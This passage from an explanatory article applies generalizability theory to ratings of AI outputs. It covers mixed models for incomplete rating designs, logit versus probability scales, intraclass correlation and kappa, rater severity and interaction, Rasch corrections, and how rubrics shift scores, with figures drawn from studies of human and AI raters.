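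*Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* describes a simulation in which small numbers of raters were the main source of bias and imprecision in reliability coefficients. In a follow-up simulation, a planned incomplete design, in which the investigator decides in advance which ratings not to collect, reduced most of these problems. Such a design can spread the same amount of work over more raters, but the hand calculation no longer works with it.

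### Incomplete ratings and mixed models

In the 960-rating design, each rater scores 40 of the 60 outputs, so different outputs have different panels of raters. An output's average depends partly on how harsh its panel was. The mean square for outputs therefore contains some rater variance, so the equations in the first table no longer hold.

Examination boards face the same problem. In *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020) used data from the double marking that British examinations use to monitor markers. The data were neither crossed nor nested, because the pairs of markers overlapped irregularly and each question had a different sample of candidates, of varying size. Bimpeh and colleagues analysed each question separately and adapted the crossed analysis to allow for missing marks.

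Chiu (1999), in *Scoring Performance Assessments Based on Judgements*, warns that using only a limited portion of the data, such as by discarding ratings until a complete block remains, can make the estimated components unstable and possibly invalid.

The usual solution now is a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed averages with random effects. A program searches for the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, using whatever ratings exist. For the 960-rating design, the two models are:

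```
unassisted:  score ~ rubric + (1 | output) + (1 | output:rubric)
                     + (1 | rater)

assisted:    score ~ rubric + (1 | output) + (1 | output:rubric)
                     + (1 | rater) + (1 | output:critique)
```

This is the notation of lme4, a package for the statistics program R. The term "rubric" gives each rubric its own average. The term "(1 | output)" gives each output its own shift up or down, and the program reports the variance of those shifts. The term "(1 | output:rubric)" covers outputs that do relatively better under one rubric than the other. Only the assisted model has a term for critiques, which estimates the critique variance. The remainder needs no term because the program always includes it. If the investigator omits the critique term, roughly half of any critique variance ends up in the output variance, where it looks like a real difference between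 outputs, and most of the rest goes into the remainder.

A single model of all 960 ratings can also estimate the correlation between output effects with and without critiques. A low correlation would mean that the critiques change the ranking of the outputs. To fit this model, the investigator codes each rating with two variables, U and A. U is 1 for an unassisted rating and 0 for an assisted one, and A is the reverse.

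```
score ~ rubric * A + (0 + U + A | output) + (1 | output:rubric)
        + (0 + U + A | rater) + (0 + A | output:critique)
```

The lme4 package estimates one remainder variance for the whole data set, which is inaccurate if raters are more consistent with critiques than without them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* simulates ratings whose noise differs between conditions. Separate fits for each condition recovered the remainder variances with a bias under 0.3%, while a combined fit returned a weighted average of them. It is therefore best to take the variance components from the separate models and use the combined model only for the correlation.

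With complete ratings and no negative estimates, a mixed model gives the same estimates as the hand calculation. Kishore's two sets of estimates were identical to three decimals. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component in the mixed model changed by more than 0.001. But if ratings are missing because raters skipped the outputs they found confusing, the remaining ratings will overstate agreement.

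In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025) used simulations to compare three ways of analysing ratings that are incomplete by design. They preferred fitting a random-effects model by maximum likelihood, the same general approach as above, and obtaining intervals by simulation. Older methods for incomplete data gave no measure of uncertainty, which Brennan called the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory.

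Incomplete designs also change the calculation of the coefficients. If half the outputs have two ratings and half have six, the error variance is the average of 0.60 / 2 and 0.60 / 6, which is 0.20. Dividing 0.60 by the average number of ratings, four, would give 0.15, which is too low. Ten Hove and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of the number of raters, which is three here and gives the correct 0.20. They also count more of the rater variance as error in the ranking when the panels overlap less. With four raters per output, the generalizability coefficient in the running example therefore lies between 0.741 (no overlap) and 0.769 (identical panels).

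Mixed-model programs such as lme4 report exactly zero instead of a negative variance, usually with a warning about a "singular" fit. Zero estimates are common in small pilots and can make a planned study look more precise than it will be. In one test, Messing used 30 of a study's 150 texts to predict the full study's error variance. Several small components came out as zero, and the prediction was 25.5% too low. The 30 texts were still enough to identify the largest components correctly.

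### Raw variances and percentage shares

Studies often report each component as a percentage of the total. These percentages are easy to read but hard to compare, because a component's share can change when only another component has changed. The invented results below show three ways assisted ratings might differ from unassisted ones. Each cell gives the variance, followed by its share.

| Component | Unassisted | Assisted: less noise | Assisted: outputs further apart | Assisted: narrower use of the scale |
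|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 (42%) | 0.50 (56%) | 1.00 (59%) | 0.25 (42%) |
| Rater | 0.10 (8%) | 0.10 (11%) | 0.10 (6%) | 0.05 (8%) |
| Remainder | 0.60 (50%) | 0.30 (33%) | 0.60 (35%) | 0.30 (50%) |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| Generalizability coefficient, one rater | 0.455 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.455 |

In the "less noise" column, the rater share rises from 8% to 11% even though raters' severity varies as much as before. A reader who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that critiques make some raters harsher.

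The "less noise" and "outputs further apart" columns have the same generalizability coefficient and similar shares. But in the first, raters who read critiques disagree less about each output. In the second, they disagree as much as they would without critiques, but the outputs' average scores are further apart. This could be because critiques help people tell good outputs from bad ones, or because all the raters of an output read the same critique and shifted their scores in the same direction. Only the raw variances show which column applies, and therefore what to investigate next.

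In the last column, the shares and the coefficient are the same as without critiques, but the raters have used a smaller part of the scale. This matters if someone compares the scores with a fixed standard, because fewer outputs will fall far above or below it.

A larger output variance is not necessarily an improvement. In Kishore's simulated data, for example, length bias helped make the variance between responses larger for the AI raters (1.089) than for the human raters (0.871).

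### Yes-or-no ratings

Some raters only answer yes or no, for example to whether an output has a serious security flaw. An analyst can code the answers as 1 and 0 and use the methods above, which gives components on the probability scale. But the variance of a yes-or-no answer depends on how common each answer is. It is 0.25 when half the answers are yes, and 0.056 when 6% or 94% are. If critiques lead raters to report flaws in 30% of outputs instead of 6%, the variance of a single answer rises from 0.056 to 0.21, even if the raters are no less consistent than before.

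The alternative is to analyse the log-odds, or logit, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 94% only to 97.7%. Small differences between probabilities near 0% or 100% therefore become large differences in log-odds.

The safety data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, April 2026) show how much the choice of scale can matter. Messing collected answers from four AI models to 36 test requests in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a request paired with an answer. Three AI judges classified every item as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures (settings for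 the randomness of a model's answers). This produced 50,760 ratings and cost about $12.

The judges called 94% of the items safe. On the probability scale, the item-by-judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance, so the judges disagreed mainly about which items were unsafe. The residual accounted for about 28%, and instruction wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. On the logit scale, the item-by-judge interaction accounted for 87% of the variance and the residual for only 1.8%.

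Both figures come from the same ratings. In a logit model, the remainder has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so a share of 1.8% implies an item-by-judge variance of roughly 160. Estimates become this large when each judge almost always repeats the same verdict on an item, because probabilities near 0 or 1 correspond to extreme log-odds. The interaction is the largest component on both scales, and that finding is more trustworthy than either percentage. Messing warns against applying the exact figures to data with a different proportion of safe items.

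Messing also used the probability-scale components to predict the error in the overall proportion of safe items under other designs:

| Change to the design | Predicted change in error variance |
|---|---|
| Twice as many items | −38.7% |
| One judge instead of three | +106% |
| Five more repetitions | less than 0.1% |

These predictions are for the average over all items, which is what a safety benchmark reports. For that purpose, the items are a sample, so adding more makes the average more dependable. Getting a dependable score for each individual output requires more judges, because rating more outputs doesn't improve the individual scores.

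The 43.9% item-by-judge share comes from AI judges, so it doesn't estimate how much human raters disagree. It also depends on which models serve as judges. When Messing repeated the analysis, the share was 60.6% for three leading closed models and 28.3% for three models with downloadable weights. The finding that repetitions add little is even less likely to hold for people, who get tired and change their minds.

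Disagreement between the AI judges did help predict where they would differ from people. In another of Messing's data sets, nine people and three AI judges assessed whether 50 responses about state institutions favoured one country over another. The AI judges always matched the human majority on the one-third of responses where their verdicts varied least, but only 54.6% of the time on the one-third where they varied most.

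### Ratings on an ordered scale

A seven-point scale has a milder version of the same problem. Analysis of variance treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although raters may be far more reluctant to give a 7. According to the textbook chapter *Reliability*, this is usually defensible when the scale has five or more roughly evenly spaced categories.

Treating ratings as continuous is less safe when scores pile up at one end of the scale. If critiques lower the average rating from 4.5 to 2, many outputs will receive a 1, and raters who disagree about how bad these outputs are can't show it. The remainder variance will fall even though the raters' opinions differ as much as before. In such cases, Kishore advises reporting the distribution of scores and checking the results against an ordinal model.

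An ordinal model assumes that a rater perceives quality on a continuous scale and divides it into categories at certain thresholds:

log-odds of a rating of k or higher = perceived quality − threshold for k

The analyst estimates the thresholds together with the variance components, which measure variation in perceived quality rather than in the numbers on the form. If the model has separate thresholds for each rater, a rater's reluctance to give a 7 shows up as a high top threshold rather than as a low opinion of the outputs.

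*Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* (Glas, Jorgensen and Ten Hove, 2025) combines such a model with generalizability theory. In one example, four raters watched six recorded lessons by each of 34 teachers and completed a form with 35 four-point questions. The first part of the combined model converts the answers into positions on a continuous scale of teaching skill. The second part splits the variance of those positions into parts for teachers, raters, occasions and their interactions.

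Variance components on the scale of perceived quality are not in squared rating points, so they aren't directly comparable with components from an ordinary analysis of variance. Even two ordinary analyses can use incompatible units. Messing had three AI judges assess how conservative 150 texts were, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then by choosing between pairs. The item-by-judge variance was 0.155 on the five-point scale and 0.067 for the choices, but its share of the total rose from 12.8% to 29.7%. The lower variance for the choices doesn't show that the judges agreed more, because a choice can only be 0 or 1, which limits how much it can vary.

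### How agreement statistics relate to the components

The intraclass correlation is the agreement statistic closest to generalizability theory, because it is a ratio of variance components. It has several versions. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) gives guidelines for choosing among six of them, according to the statistical model and the intended use of the ratings. With the components of the running example, four common versions give the following values:

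| Version | One rater | Average of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (ignores rater severity) | 0.50 / 1.10 = 0.455 | 0.50 / 0.62 = 0.806 |
| Agreement (counts rater severity as error) | 0.50 / 1.20 = 0.417 | 0.50 / 0.64 = 0.781 |

The consistency version is the generalizability coefficient and the agreement version is the dependability coefficient. The two can differ widely on the same data, so one study might report an intraclass correlation of 0.81 where another would report 0.42. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark note that the choice of coefficient can change the verdict on a single data set from poor to almost perfect, which allows researchers to pick the most flattering one. They recommend choosing according to how the scores will be used, and argue that a study should seldom,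 if ever, treat raters as fixed.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical ratings, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. This averages 2 × (0.10 + 0.60) = 1.40 for two raters' scores of the same output, and 2 × 1.20 = 2.40 for scores from different raters of different outputs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.40 / 2.40 = 0.417, which equals the agreement version of the intraclass correlation for one rater, though the two differ slightly in small samples. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

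Alpha describes a single rater, so it can be low even when the average score is reliable. The nine raters in Messing's study of state institutions had an alpha of only 0.38, but the intraclass correlation for their average was 0.85. The standard formula for averaging over raters connects the two figures: 9 × 0.38 / (1 + 8 × 0.38) = 0.85.

Cohen's kappa in its basic form has no simple relation to the variance components of a seven-point rating, because it treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as equal to one between 1 and 7. A weighted version penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, and averages about 0.417 over pairs of raters in the example. Kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. If two raters agree on 92% of yes-or-no answers, kappa is 0.84 when each says yes half the time, but 0.29 when each says yes 94% of the time.

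None of these statistics distinguishes severe raters from erratic ones. If the rater variance were 0.60 and the remainder 0.10, alpha would still be 0.417, but correcting for severity would remove six-sevenths of the disagreement instead of one-seventh.

The statistics also don't account for the critique. Suppose we add a critique variance of 0.15 to the running example. If every rater of an output reads a different critique, alpha is 0.50 / 1.35 = 0.37. If they all read the same one, alpha rises to 0.65 / 1.35 = 0.48, even though the raters are no better at judging the output.

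## How much variance comes from the raters

Raters who read the same critique can still score an output differently, for several reasons. One rater may be harsher than the others on everything (a difference in severity). Two raters may rank the outputs differently because each has a lasting opinion of particular outputs (a rater-by-output interaction). A single rater may also give the same output a 5 on Monday and a 3 on Friday (inconsistency). In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call these level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

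### Matching the remedy to the component

| Kind of disagreement | Variance component | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Rater | Adjusting each rater's scores |
| Rater-by-output interaction | Output by rater | More raters, or clearer criteria if raters understand the rubric differently |
| Inconsistency | Residual | More raters, or repeat ratings by the same raters |

In the running example, the remainder of 0.60 combines interaction and inconsistency, which repeat ratings can separate. Suppose raters score some outputs again a week later, and the difference between a rater's two scores for the same output has a variance of 0.50. Each difference contains the noise of two ratings, so inconsistency accounts for half of that variance, or 0.25, of the remainder. The interaction accounts for the other 0.35.

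If every rater scores every output, the remedies have these effects on the generalizability coefficient:

| Ratings of each output | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 0.600 | 0.455 |
| One rater, once, adjusted for severity | 0.600 | 0.455 |
| One rater, twice | 0.475 | 0.513 |
| One rater, a very large number of times | 0.350 | 0.588 |
| Two raters, once each | 0.300 | 0.625 |

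Adjusting for rater severity raises the dependability coefficient from 0.417 to 0.455 but doesn't change the ranking here. Averaging one person's repeated ratings of the file function doesn't remove that person's particular opinion of it. A second rater costs about as much as a second rating by the same person and also reduces the interaction's contribution to error, so repeat ratings are mainly useful for diagnosis.

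*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* presents evidence of one cause of inconsistency, assimilation, in which the score for one essay is pulled towards the score for the previous one. If each rater sees the essays in a different random order, assimilation adds to the residual. Experts can also be very inconsistent. In a study of breast biopsies by Jackson and colleagues, pathologists who saw the same slides again repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline category.

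### What essay readers disagreed about

The best-known evidence on rater disagreement comes from essay grading. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Of the papers, 94% received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five.

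This spread makes the readers' disagreement look larger than it is, because a large panel will produce some extreme grades even if most readers roughly agree. If a paper's grades are approximately normal around the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, 53 readers will typically use seven or eight different grades. The correlations between readers are more informative. Their median was .31, and differences in severity can't have lowered it, because a correlation does not change when one reader grades everything two points lower.

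A correlation of .31 between two readers corresponds to a generalizability coefficient of .31 for one reader. This means that, apart from severity, about 69% of the variance in a typical reader's grades was interaction or inconsistency. Reaching a coefficient of .80 would take nine such readers per paper. Diederich and colleagues wanted to study grading without common criteria, so these figures probably don't apply well to raters who share a rubric.

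Some of the interaction was predictable. Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis to group readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together, and found five "schools of thought", which emphasized ideas, organization, style, mechanics and wording. A reader's profession was not a good guide to their standards, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. There is reason for caution about such groups, because in an earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found considerable general agreement among 20 readers grading 38 essays, and three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance.

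### Raters compared with writing tasks

Later studies of writing tests varied the writing task as well as the rater, and usually found that the choice of task affected scores more than the choice of rater. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, collected 12 texts from each of 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12, three in each of four genres. Panels of three student teachers scored the texts.

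| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Pupil | 10% |
| Genre | 11% |
| Pupil by genre | 4% |
| Task within genre | 2% |
| Pupil by task | 19% |
| Rater within task | 18% |
| Remainder, including pupil by rater | 36% |

Bouwer and colleagues estimate that genre and task together accounted for twice as much variance as raters. That comparison leaves out the remaining variance, which includes raters' differing opinions of individual texts. If these opinions make up half of the remaining variance, raters and tasks matter about equally. *Dependability of New ESL Writing Test Scores*, by Lee and Kantor, tested possible tasks for a new version of the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and also found that adding tasks was more efficient than adding ratings of each essay. Raters can differ very little in severity. In a performance assessment that Brennan uses as an example in *Generalizability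 Theory and Performance Assessment*, the variance between raters was 0.003, compared with 0.092 between tasks and 0.298 between test takers.

These studies were designed to measure writers, so a difference in quality between a pupil's letter and the same pupil's story counted as error. A study of AI outputs usually scores the texts themselves, so that difference is part of what it measures. Among texts on the same task in the Dutch study, the pupil, pupil-by-genre and pupil-by-task components add up to 33% of the total variance. With one rater for all of these texts, the generalizability coefficient would be 33 / (33 + 36) = 0.48, compared with a correlation of 0.32 between scores for two different texts by the same pupil. The advice from writing research to spend money on tasks rather than raters therefore doesn't apply to scoring individual outputs.

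The study of AP Chinese essays, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, gives all the components for human raters. Thirty college students each wrote two stories from a series of pictures and two replies to emails. Two experienced AP exam raters and seven AI models scored the resulting 120 essays from 0 to 6. For the human raters, the variances of the overall scores were:

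| Source | Stories | Email replies |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 |
| Task | 0.090 | 0.103 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.297 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| Task by rater | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 |

With one rater and one task, the generalizability coefficient for a student's ability is .566 for stories and .535 for email replies. Treating the task as fixed raises the coefficients to .750 and .850. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* warns that these higher figures, which correspond to the usual correlation between raters, overstate how well a score generalizes to other tasks. They are still the right figures if the only goal is to rank essays written for one task.

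The two raters agreed fairly well on the essays. For stories, the variance that would change the ranking of essays on one task is 0.059 + 0.068 = 0.127, and severity adds another 0.091. The severity figure is very uncertain because there were only two raters.

The AI raters differed less in severity than the human raters, with variances of 0.036 for stories and 0.000 for email replies, but they disagreed more about the ranking. Their residuals were 0.311 and 0.396, more than four times the human ones. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient for the overall score was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the AI raters. Checking only whether raters had similar averages would have favored the AI raters, even though they were less reliable.

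Training could plausibly reduce severity differences more than interaction, because it is easier to tell a harsh rater to score higher than to change that rater's opinion of a particular text. Bouwer and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing experienced teachers' scores on the persuasive letters with those of the student teachers. The variance between raters was 18% of the total for the experienced teachers and 24% for the student teachers, while the remainder hardly differed, at 35% and 36%. The groups differed in experience rather than training, and the comparison covers just one genre, so it doesn't show what training would achieve.

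### Raters of AI outputs

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a much larger set of ratings, from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. The data contain 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians about whether a response met a particular criterion. Differences between physicians in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8%. Adjusting for rater severity would be nearly useless here. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual pass rates lowered the overall rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

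Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as interaction plus inconsistency, which overstates both. Their model has no term for the individual case (one response judged on one criterion), so the residual also includes differences between cases on which the physicians agreed. Their other results allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no judgments the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. Subtracting the physician variance of 0.004 leaves 0.106, about 58% of the total variance of 0.181. Together, interaction and inconsistency are still the largest source of variance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't be used to separate interaction from inconsistency.

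In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight AI systems summarize sentences in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every system's summaries of 290 sentences from 1 to 5. The raters differed greatly in severity, with averages of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, but this could not favour any system because each rater scored all of them. The interaction between raters and systems was the more serious problem. The raters disagreed about which systems were best, and removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases.

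In a common analysis, which averages the three raters' scores and treats the 290 sentences as the only source of chance variation, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a random sample, none of the differences was significant. The raters disagreed about the systems partly because they responded differently to length. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's.

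Rating more sentences would not help, because it would not reduce the raters' disagreement about the systems. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a coefficient of 0.80 would take 27 raters, which is probably too optimistic. The mean square for systems (11.85) is smaller than the mean square for the system-by-rater interaction (20.25), so the usual estimate of the variance between systems is negative. The data give no evidence of any difference between the systems that a larger panel could measure.

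Asking people to choose between two outputs removes severity, because a harsh rater is equally harsh on both, but interaction remains. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by different AI models this way. In 12 of 18 comparisons, how often the reasoning model's story was chosen varied more between people than between pairs of stories. GPT-5's stories seemed clearly better overall than GPT-4o's when the analysis accounted only for which stories were sampled, but the difference was no longer significant when it also accounted for which people were sampled.

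The table below compares the rating studies. Its last column is approximate and includes all identified interactions between raters and what they rated.

| Ratings | Severity | Interaction and inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese stories, human raters | 13% | 18% |
| Chinese email replies, human raters | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch pupils' texts | 18% | 36% |
| HealthBench responses | 2% | 58% |
| Emoji summaries | 29% | at least 55% |

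The percentages depend on how much the texts differed in quality, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean the raters were bad. But severity is the smaller part in every row, and it is the only part that adjusting scores can remove.

### Correcting scores for severity

The simplest adjustment subtracts each rater's effect from all of that rater's scores. This is fair only if the outputs that rater scored were of typical quality.

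The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the outputs and the severity of the raters together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to human ratings of AI-written summaries. For each pair of neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, the model is:

log-odds of the higher score = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold

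Criterion difficulty is included because outputs may do better on coherence, for example, than on coverage. The threshold again reflects a rater's reluctance to give the higher score. Suppose the file function has a quality of 0.4, and the difficulty and the threshold are both zero. A rater of average severity (zero) has log-odds of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of giving a 4 rather than a 3. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.6 and the chance is 35%. The software estimates the qualities and severities that best fit all the ratings. A 3 from the harsh rater therefore leads to a higher quality estimate than a 3 from a lenient rater. The method requires raters to overlap, as in the 960-rating design.

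Letting thresholds differ between raters can also correct for centrality, a preference for the middle of the scale. Such a rater might give scores of 3, 4 and 5 to outputs that others score 2, 4 and 6. In generalizability theory, this counts as interaction, even though everyone ranks the outputs in the same order. The Rasch model can treat this rater's 5 as roughly equivalent to a 6 from the others.

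Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to summaries of 639 news articles. The data came from an OpenAI study of training with human feedback, which compared 19 sources of summaries, including several AI models, human writers, and the first three sentences of each article. Raters scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Agreement was moderate at best, with weighted kappas from .31 to .50. T5 had the highest raw average of any model, but after adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

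The new ranking needs checking, because correcting for rater severity should not have changed the order much. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's scores by similar amounts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, because a model that included the source as a facet could not be estimated. Scores from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share a common scale. Some of the change in rank may therefore come from the scaling, or from raters being harsher on some sources than on others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept.

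A single severity value also can't describe a rater who is strict about some things and lenient about others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a Rasch model to compare AI and human raters of hateful comments, and added a term for each combination of rater and question. The AI raters were less severe than expected on the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech, but they interpreted the questions about extreme content more literally than people did. These terms can show where raters differ, but an investigator has to decide whose interpretation is right before using them to correct the scores.

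### Disagreement about values

Some researchers object to treating all disagreement as error. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that not every item has one true label, and that people also disagree because the content is ambiguous or the guidelines are incomplete. Basile and colleagues proposed that evaluations model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. If some raters value accuracy and others value style, their average score may be one that neither group would give, and the difference between the groups is useful to anyone who has to serve both.

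Generalizability theory handles this through the choice of universe. Suppose that, of the interaction variance of 0.35 in the running example, 0.15 comes from differences between groups of programmers, such as security engineers and web developers, and 0.20 from differences within the groups. For one rating, the choice of universe has these effects:

| Acceptable raters | Universe-score variance | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
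|---|---|---|---|
| All programmers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.455 |
| Security engineers only | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.591 |

In the second row, the 0.15 is no longer error, because the score is meant to represent only what security engineers think. If both groups matter, the investigator can treat the group as a fixed facet and report a separate score for each. Researchers in writing assessment have a similar dispute. Bouwer and colleagues note that some of them consider differences in how well a person writes on different tasks to be part of writing ability, not measurement error.

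The variance components can't show whether a disagreement is legitimate. If one rater misses the faulty path test and gives the file function a 6, while another notices it and gives a 3, the gap doesn't reflect different values. But raters who both understand the bug may reasonably disagree about how much it matters in a script for private use. To tell these cases apart, the investigator can ask raters which faults they found, point out any they missed, and let them revise their scores. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect their priorities. The investigator should keep the original scores, since raters may change their answers just to agree with the investigator.

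The HealthBench data suggest that missing information causes some of the disagreement. Other physicians had classified the health questions by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Clearer questions might therefore remove some disagreement without suppressing anyone's views. However, the categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They also don't measure differences in values, since two physicians can agree that the evidence is uncertain and still disagree about how much risk an answer should accept.

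## How much variance comes from the rubric and the error categories

Raters can also disagree because of the rubric. It determines which faults count and how a judgment becomes a number, so two rubrics can produce different scores for the same output even if raters notice the same faults.

### Three ways to score an output

In holistic scoring, a rater gives each output one overall mark. In analytic scoring, the rater gives a separate mark for each criterion, such as correctness, security and readability. In error marking, the rater highlights each fault and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns these marks into a score. For the file function with the faulty path test, the results might look like this:

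| Format | What the rater records | Where raters can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 4 out of 7 | How much the flaw should count against code that otherwise works |
| Analytic | Correctness 6, security 1, readability 7 | How good the function is on each criterion, and which criterion the flaw belongs to |
| Error marking | Path test: security, major | Whether there is an error, where it is, what kind it is and how severe |

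The formats differ in who decides how much each fault matters. In holistic scoring, each rater decides, so a rater who cares mainly about security may give the function a 2 while one who values readable code gives it a 5. In the other two formats, the investigator decides by choosing weights for the criteria or the severities. This removes one source of rater-by-output interaction, but the weights may be poor. For example, weighting the three analytic marks equally gives an average of 4.7, which is higher than the holistic mark because good readability offsets a flaw that could expose private files.

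### Main effects and interactions

A rubric can affect scores in two ways. The invented scores below are averages over a very large panel of raters, so rater error does not affect them.

| Output | Original rubric | Stricter rubric | Rubric that emphasizes security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but safe file function | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| File function with the faulty test | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Sorting function | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
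| Date parser | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both alternative rubrics lower the average score by one point, which is the rubric's main effect. The stricter rubric lowers every score equally, so the ranking of the four outputs stays the same. The security rubric also produces an interaction, because it lowers some scores more than others and raises one. The slow but safe function moves from last place to second.

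Only the interaction can distort comparisons between outputs scored with the same rubric. The main effect still matters if a developer compares scores with a fixed standard, or compares this year's scores with last year's after rewriting the rubric.

In a study with a single rubric, the rubric is a hidden facet, so its interaction with the outputs can't be separated from the output variance. Suppose that, of the output variance of 0.50 in the running example, 0.40 would remain under any suitable rubric and 0.10 is specific to this one. Even with unlimited raters, the scores would correlate at only 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 with those from another suitable rubric. If the investigator wants to generalize over rubrics, the generalizability coefficient for one rater falls from 0.455 to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.60) = 0.364.

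The 0.10 is error only if the rubrics word the same criteria differently, in which case averaging over several wordings would reduce it. If one rubric includes security and another does not, the investigator has to choose one or report a score for each.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* found a large main effect and a large interaction in AI raters' scores. Four models gave treatment advice for 16 invented diabetes patients, then scored the advice from 0 to 100 on seven questions. They scored each piece of advice both with and without a rubric written for that patient, which produced 580,608 scores.

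The average score on each question was between 74 and 78 without the rubric and between 27 and 66 with it. The smallest drop, 7.7 points, was on whether the advice took account of the patient's other illnesses. The largest, 49.6 points, was on cost-effectiveness, which depended on Korean insurance rules. The rubric gave raters specific requirements they could not have inferred from general medical knowledge.

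Because of the interaction, a hospital choosing between Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 would have reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric. On all seven questions, advice from Gemma-4 scored higher than advice from Qwen-3.5 without the rubric and lower with it. The rubric also changed how severe the raters were relative to one another. As a rater, Gemma-4 gave scores 11.5 to 14.7 points higher than Qwen-3.5 did without the rubric, but between 7.1 points lower and 1.1 points higher with it. A severity correction estimated without the rubric would therefore have been badly wrong with it, and vice versa.

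The rubric's content may not account for all of these effects, because the scoring format also changed. With the rubric, raters gave each required element 0, 1 or 2 points, and a formula converted the total to a percentage. Without it, they gave a score out of 100 directly. The study also had no human raters for comparison.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about human judges. One of its data sets contains five AI responses to each of 50 instructions. Three experts gave every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction. Huynh and colleagues ranked the responses by overall score and by the proportion of yes answers. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus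 the share in the opposite order, was about 0.53. Ignoring ties, the rankings therefore agreed on about three-quarters of pairs, even though the same experts had judged the same responses against the same requirements.

Rating noise explains some of the mismatch. Another likely cause is that the proportion of yes answers gives every requirement equal weight, while an expert giving an overall score can treat one failure as decisive.

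### Do rubrics make people agree?

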